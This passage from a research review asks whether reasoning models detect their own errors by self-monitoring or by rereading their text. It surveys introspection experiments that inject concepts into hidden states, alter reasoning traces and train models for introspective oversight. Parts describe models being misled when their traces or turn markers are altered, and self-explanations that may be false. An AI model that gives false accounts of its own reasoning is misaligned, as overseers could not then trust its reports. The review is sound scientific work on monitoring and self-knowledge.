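In a second experiment, 174 other people gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. The people who later missed the switch changed 20 per cent of their wrong answers and 24 per cent of their right ones, so their changes did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. When they later saw the same arguments labelled as someone else's, they rejected 69 per cent of those for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones. With changes or rejections of wrong answers counted as hits, d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.7.

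Trouche and colleagues conclude that people judge other people's arguments more critically and more accurately than their own. The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of authorship, because participants who had answered wrongly now saw the right answer on the screen, labelled as their own earlier choice. They had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, whereas nobody had pointed out the right answer when they justified their quick one. Some participants may also have rejected the argument simply to keep the answer they thought was theirs, but this alone wouldn't make them more likely to reject wrong answers than right ones.

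The most similar-looking machine result is that ordinary models tend to leave an error alone in their own reply but correct it in a user's message (Section 5). The causes are probably different. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion, and that they normally agree with their own conclusions. The models may have stopped simply because the error came at the end of their reply.

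Authorship seems to matter less for reasoning models. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when reasoning traces had been altered. The models detected changes with only modest accuracy, and did about as well on their own traces as on those of other models. People are lenient towards their own arguments, and a model that remembered how it had reasoned would be expected to do better on its own traces, but the results show neither pattern. However, the task was to detect tampering, and a model could be poor at that and still be good at finding mistakes.

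### How the cases compare

| Case | What the check examines | Route | Can the person or model report the result? | Does it matter who produced the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists' reports | Words on the screen | Reading | Yes | No, typists accepted the computer's changes as their own |
| Typists' speed | Keystrokes | Information from making the movements | Their reports didn't reflect it | Yes, only their own errors slowed them |
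| Speech, comprehension account | Spoken words and inner speech | The system that understands others, plus the intended message | Yes | Yes, where the error depends on what the speaker meant |
| Speech, conflict account | Competition between words or sounds | The production system itself | Not necessarily | Yes, only the speaker has this signal |
| Solving problems aloud | Results and steps | Noticing oddities, checking | Yes | Not for errors visible in the work |
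| Judging arguments | An argument and its conclusion | Reading | Yes | Yes, people seem more lenient towards their own |
| Reasoning models' revisions | Mostly the written trace | Mostly rereading, on present evidence | Yes, though explanations of the cause may be false | Little, in most tests so far |

Written revisions by reasoning models most resemble the typists' reports and the way people catch errors while solving problems aloud. Like the typists, models also accept blame for changes that someone else made. The evidence that models have a counterpart to the typists' inner loop comes mainly from the "bread" experiment and the concentrated probabilities that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured. Neither involved a model correcting a mistake in its reasoning.

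The comparison is imperfect, partly because a typist knows both which key she pressed and which letter appeared, and the two can disagree. A language model presses no key, because the program running it picks each token. The model's closest equivalent to a record of the keystroke is its hidden state just before the token, which shows which tokens it favoured but not which one was picked.

Timing is also less informative in a model. People slow down after errors and take longer over answers that feel wrong, but a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, even after a mistake. Researchers have to look for signs like hesitation in its probabilities or in how much it writes, and both also vary with problem difficulty.

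People and models also differ in how they identify their own earlier text. About half of Trouche's participants failed to recognise an argument they had written a few minutes earlier, perhaps because they remembered the gist and not the wording. A model has the exact wording of its trace in its input, usually with markers showing which parts belong to its own turn. It can therefore attribute a line to itself without remembering writing it, and anyone who changes the text or the markers can mislead it.

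Finally, models learned from people's writing how to comment on errors (Section 1). When a model apologises for "rowboat" or complains about its fingers, it may sound like a typist because of that writing, not because the two detect errors in similar ways.

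## What evidence would distinguish self-monitoring from re-evaluating the content?

Self-monitoring and re-evaluation of content can both explain why a model corrects its mistakes well (Section 2), so success at correction can't be used to distinguish them. An experiment has to change something that should affect correction under one explanation but not the other.

The obvious test is whether the way a model produced the words in its trace affects its revisions, which should happen only if the model monitors itself. Most researchers who have looked for such an effect have asked models about their own hidden states, to test an ability they call introspection, rather than studying corrections. Their results still bear on revision, because a model couldn't monitor its own processing without usable information about it.

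### Two conditions

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test must meet two conditions before a good score counts as introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which means nobody could get the right answer from the input alone. If a model says it found an olympiad problem difficult, it may be right, but anyone who had read the problem could have given the same answer.

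The other condition is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own task-solving states, such as "my answer was a guess". Privileged access to hidden states isn't enough, because every computation in a language model uses them. A model uses them to label a film review as positive, and nobody thinks that is introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grow unusually large. The rule could reliably detect tampering using information that outsiders lack, without monitoring the hidden state as such.

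They compare this with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. The four-queens program (Section 4) uses its list of columns to find safe squares. A reflective version could also check how long the list is, or which part of the program last changed it, and act on that. All language models use their hidden states, but to meet the second condition they must also have something like these descriptions.

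Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct test for whether one state represents another, partly because philosophers disagree about what representation requires. They list properties that would make the claim more credible. Applied to a supposed signal for "this step went badly", these properties imply that the signal should respond to different ways a step can go badly, such as a guess or an unlucky draw. The rest of the model should use the signal, for instance to hedge or to check the step. The signal should also not just track the cue that usually triggers it. If that cue is a hard problem, the signal should stay low when a hard step goes well.

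*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that a signal for a model's opinion of an answer is easy to mistake for a signal of the answer's correctness, because the opinion is usually right. Lu examined cases in four models where the model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one, and the supposed correctness signals often followed the opinion. This doesn't show that the models represent their opinions as opinions, since a model's sense of what is true will match its opinion anyway.

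Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require much less than Singh and colleagues do. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, they count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it, even by way of the model's own text. In their example, a Gemini model running at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are sampled, correctly inferred that setting from its own consistent, unadventurous replies. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which a model must judge its own temperature better than another model that sees the same text. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models failed this test.

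Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, a model that rereads its trace and correctly writes "I miscounted" could count as introspecting. The definition is reasonable for some purposes, but it includes cases that re-evaluating the content fully explains, so it can't distinguish self-monitoring from re-evaluation.

### Tests that a model can pass from the input

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) seemed to show that models can read their own hidden states. They chose a direction in a model's hidden states, sorted sentences into two groups by where the sentences' hidden states fell along it, and showed the model some sentences with their group labels. The model then labelled new sentences better than chance.

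But the sentences described good and bad deeds, and some of the directions came from a probe trained to tell these apart, so the model could find the pattern by reading the sentences. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the good and bad labels before training the probe, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Other directions came from a method that uses no labels. On these, a simple classifier matched or beat the model, although it saw only the fixed codes for words before any layer processes them.

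Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether two models could predict the strength of their own beliefs. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" along with a false claim that the answer is New York. They measured each answer's strength by converting the hidden states into text and counting how often the answer appeared, then sorted the strengths into low, medium and high. The models were given 30 labelled examples, without being told what the levels meant, and had to predict the level for new questions. On factual questions, the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

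Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier only on the codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the question or the false claim. It scored 50 to 57 per cent. They suspect it relied on simple properties such as how common a name is.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also ran a test whose result the input text can't explain. They added a hidden state representing the false answer and kept the text the same. Gemma 3 27B then rated the false answer's strength as high in 47 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its rating from its representations of the names, one of which the researchers had changed. The rating would then change without the model monitoring itself. The experiment therefore meets the first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the second.

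### Placing a concept inside a model

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* avoids the problem with the input by changing the hidden states directly. The researcher obtained a representation of "bread" by recording a model's hidden states for "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. The researcher then added the difference to the hidden states in a different conversation, in which the model had learned that someone might inject thoughts into its mind. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection before writing the word, and named the concept, in about 20 per cent of trials. The publicly available Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

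The paper sets four criteria for introspective awareness: the report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, that dependence must not run through the model's own output, and the model must represent the state as its own. The paper says it doesn't show the last one directly. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researcher asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

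In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 per cent. Neither model reported one in its trials without an injection (30 and 50 respectively). But the models named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of cases. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75 per cent were "apple".

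The models seemed to detect that something was odd without knowing what it was, and then guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones came as late as 43 words in, presumably because the injected concept needed time to influence the text. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but at many layers it mentioned the concept less often.

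Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen control questions whose answer was obviously no. For injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, it said in 29 per cent of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that such models can introspect. The control questions suggest that injection also makes a model more likely to agree with strange claims, so the raw detection rates overstate the ability.

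Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect changes to their hidden states or just notice that something is unusual. The original experiment couldn't distinguish these because both were true in exactly the same trials. The researchers added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its hidden states were unchanged. Two of the models that detected injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even with a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the text, these models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

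The result undermines the claim that the models specifically detect injections. It is weaker evidence against self-monitoring because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a process could track the model's own states without identifying the source of a disturbance. A prompt about an obsession also changes the hidden states, through the text. But a signal that responds equally to odd text and odd processing would be a poor guide to whether a model had made a mistake or was reading one.

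### A circuit for reporting a change

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test in which a general tendency to say yes helps a model less. They showed a model ten labelled words, added a concept to the hidden state at one of them or at none, and asked which word they had changed. They scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue.

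Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, three small models found the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. On trials with no change, they correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent. The researchers had kept only the concepts that each model located best, so these are favourable cases. When they added a random direction of the same size instead, accuracy fell below chance. That counts against the simplest version of the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, because a detector that responded only to size should have responded to both concepts and random directions.

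Zou and colleagues then found two small groups of attention heads. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When they replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with those from an undisturbed run, the model answered "none" more often, even if they supplied the router heads with the correct location. So the model failed to report the change even though the information about it was still there.

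On one view, detecting an anomaly in one's own states is a form of introspection, not a rival explanation, as long as the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply put it into words. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some support for treating the two together. It trained models to report some of their own low-level signals and found that the components that detect anomalies also produce these reports. But it leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access.

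### Words put in a model's mouth

The "bread" experiment (Section 7) is closer to error correction, because the model judges its own output. The researcher repeated it with 50 pairs of a sentence and an unrelated word, and included a control that injected a different word from the one placed in the model's response. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the placed word more readily after a matching injection than after a non-matching one, so the disturbance from an injection doesn't by itself explain the change. The effect was greatest slightly past the middle of the network, but the model noticed injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

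A model could decide whether it meant to say "bread" by consulting what it had been about to say, or by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" is a likely response. The injection changed the hidden states at the sentence, so rereading it would also make "bread" seem more fitting. The researcher confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence, which shows that the injection hadn't erased the text. But a model could copy a sentence correctly and still misjudge what it is about, so this check doesn't fully rule out rereading.

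### Does a model know its own work better?

Another kind of test compares a model with an outsider. Napa and colleagues altered the reasoning traces of four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) in half of cases. For example, they inserted an irrelevant step, deleted the second half of the trace, or replaced it with another model's. They warned the models that the trace might have changed and asked whether it had.

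The models' scores were modest on both their own traces and other models' (Section 9), with small differences that sometimes favoured their own traces and sometimes the others'. The scores were often not significantly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and in early trials without a warning they were at chance. When told that a single step had changed, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 43 to 90 per cent of cases, but a deleted or reworded step in only a few per cent.

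A reworded step should look slightly improbable to the model that wrote the original, so a model that used this information would have had an advantage with its own traces. The four models tested showed no sign of this advantage. Most of the changes introduced no error, so this tests only self-knowledge. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the strongest closed models because their developers don't let outsiders insert text into a trace.

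Models seem to have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. In one task, the model predicts a particular word of the reply it would give to a prompt. In another, it predicts what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

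This advantage can be explained without monitoring. Discussing an earlier study of the same type, Singh and colleagues point out that a model can work out internally what it would say and then read off the property in question. An outsider can't run that computation, so the first condition is met, but the model represents only its answer, not how it reached it. None of the benchmark's tasks involves finding an error.

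Other comparisons between a model and outside models have had mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer was more helpful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

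*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to testing self-monitoring. It trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about the original model's conduct. The trained version reached an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript, and other models given the same training data did substantially worse. So a model can learn to use information about itself that other models have difficulty getting. The study doesn't show that models use this information without such training, and its questions concerned unwanted behaviour rather than errors in reasoning steps.

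### Can a model change its own hidden states?

Monitoring is of little use without control, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) tested control directly. It adapted a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. A model wrote the same sentence 50 times. After each repetition it received a score from 0 to 100, which a probe for a property such as positive sentiment calculated from the model's hidden states. The researchers told the model to raise the score but not what it measured, and someone reading the conversation couldn't have worked it out.

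The result was largely negative. Across four open models, the effect was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons. More than half of those 45 used the same set of sentences, and all the effects were small. In the results the researchers report in most detail, the probe's reading rose over the session even when the scores were random.

Models can change their hidden states when they know the target. Claude models, for example, represented "aquariums" more strongly while copying an unrelated sentence if the prompt told them to think about aquariums. Aoki and colleagues instead required the model to discover the target from its own states. A model that fails at this might still be capable of simpler monitoring, just as a person might be able to tell that she is unsure of an answer but unable to raise a score computed from a pattern in her brain that nobody has described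 to her.

### Designs that could separate the readings

The table sets out five designs and what each reading predicts.

| Design | If the model re-evaluates content | If the model monitors itself | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model meets identical errors, some its own and some another's | It corrects both equally often | It treats its own differently, using information about how it made them | Napa and colleagues found no advantage for own traces, but tested altered traces, not mistakes |
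| An outside model reads the same trace | An equally able outsider does as well | The model does better on its own work | Mixed, and mostly for predicting behaviour |
| Researchers change an internal state and keep the text fixed | Revision changes only if the model's grasp of the problem or text does | Revision follows the record of how the step arose | Models report some changes, and Claude accepts words it would otherwise disown |
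| The model learns that its own reliability has dropped | The news works like a warning about any author | The model re-checks the steps that the news puts in doubt, and only its own | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found slightly weaker beliefs |
| Researchers disable checking and leave solving intact | The model also stops finding errors in other people's work | The model misses its own errors but still finds other people's | Zou and colleagues blocked reports of injected states, not corrections |

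The first design is hard to run because a model that receives the same tokens in the same positions computes the same hidden states whoever wrote them (Section 1), so authorship alone can't change its behaviour. Researchers have to change something else, such as whether the error appears in the user's message or the model's reply, and that change may itself explain the result, as with the blind spot (Section 5).

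They could instead have two models, A and B, look for errors in each other's traces and their own:

own-error advantage = ½ [(A on A's errors − B on A's errors) + (B on B's errors − A on B's errors)]

If model A catches 40 per cent of its own errors and 70 per cent of B's, while model B catches 60 per cent of A's and 50 per cent of its own, the models' average advantage on their own errors is ½ [(40 − 60) + (50 − 70)] = −20 points. Each model is worse than the other at finding its own errors, which would be unsurprising under either self-monitoring or re-evaluation, because a model tends to find its own best guesses plausible. A positive advantage wouldn't distinguish the two either. If A's errors are mostly unlucky draws on problems that A can solve and B can't, A will correct more of them by working the problems again.

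The reliability design gives the model a written warning that an ability is unreliable. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told models that their memory for facts was unreliable, and the strength of the right answer fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama. This resembles the case of the pilot who learns she may be short of oxygen (Section 6), but the researchers didn't measure whether the models checked more. A full version would tell the model that its own multiplication, or another model's, had become unreliable, and then count how often it re-checked multiplications and additions in its own work and in the other model's. Even if the model re-checked mainly the calculations covered by the warning, this would only show that it can connect a warning with its own lines. It wouldn't show privileged access, because an outsider who had read the warning could check the same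 lines.

Earlier experiments have partly tested the effect of disabling the check. Lee and colleagues switched off attention heads that compared results with a target in the prompt (Section 7), which removed a check on content. To distinguish self-monitoring from re-evaluation, researchers would also have to test the disabled model on other people's errors. Subtracting the critique vector (Section 3) made models worse both at finding faults in others' solutions and at recovering from planted errors, which hints at a shared mechanism. Nobody seems to have looked for a component whose removal affects only a model's corrections of its own mistakes.

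### An experiment on a single sum

The most informative experiment still untried would change an internal state during ordinary reasoning, in a case like the pencil trace, where the model gives 7 the highest probability after "3 + 4 =" but the program samples 6.

1. Let the model continue many times and count how often it corrects the 6.
2. Replace the stored hidden state just before the 6 with one from a run in which the model favoured 6. Leave the text and all the other hidden states alone, and count again.
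3. Do the reverse with a correct line. Where the text gives "3 + 4 = 7", insert a stored state that favours 6, and count how often the model doubts the sum.

If the model detects its error by comparing the text with what it had been about to write, it should make fewer corrections in the second step and start to flag correct sums as errors in the third. If it only recalculates 3 + 4, neither should happen. The third step is better evidence because the text gives the model no reason to doubt a correct sum.

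Two controls are necessary. A change of the same size in an unrelated direction should have less effect, and the model should still answer 7 when asked for 3 + 4 at that point. Researchers would also have to choose sums that the model can redo from the earlier tokens, because otherwise it might only be able to get the answer from the stored state.

Even after a positive result, a defender of the content reading could say that the stored state is part of how the model reads the line, so changing it only made the model misread the line. To answer this, the researchers would have to show that the same change doesn't affect the model's judgement of the sum when it checks the line as someone else's work. The defender could still say that the mismatch signal is a simple alarm that represents nothing about the model's reasoning. The dispute would then be about the second condition, and the relevant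 evidence would be the properties that Singh and colleagues list.

A defender of self-monitoring can reply to the negative results so far. Most of the tests ask for a report, and people's behaviour can respond to errors they don't report, as with the typists who slowed down after errors that the screen had hidden (Section 9). Napa and colleagues asked models for a verdict on a trace and didn't measure whether an altered step made them hesitate or check more. Most of the tests also used models far weaker than the best ones. These replies explain how monitoring could exist undetected, but they aren't evidence for it. They would be much weaker if a strong model revised its work in exactly the same way whatever researchers did to its stored states.

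Outside researchers can already run the experiment on open models, since they can read and change those models' hidden states. Only the developers of the strongest closed models can run it on those models.
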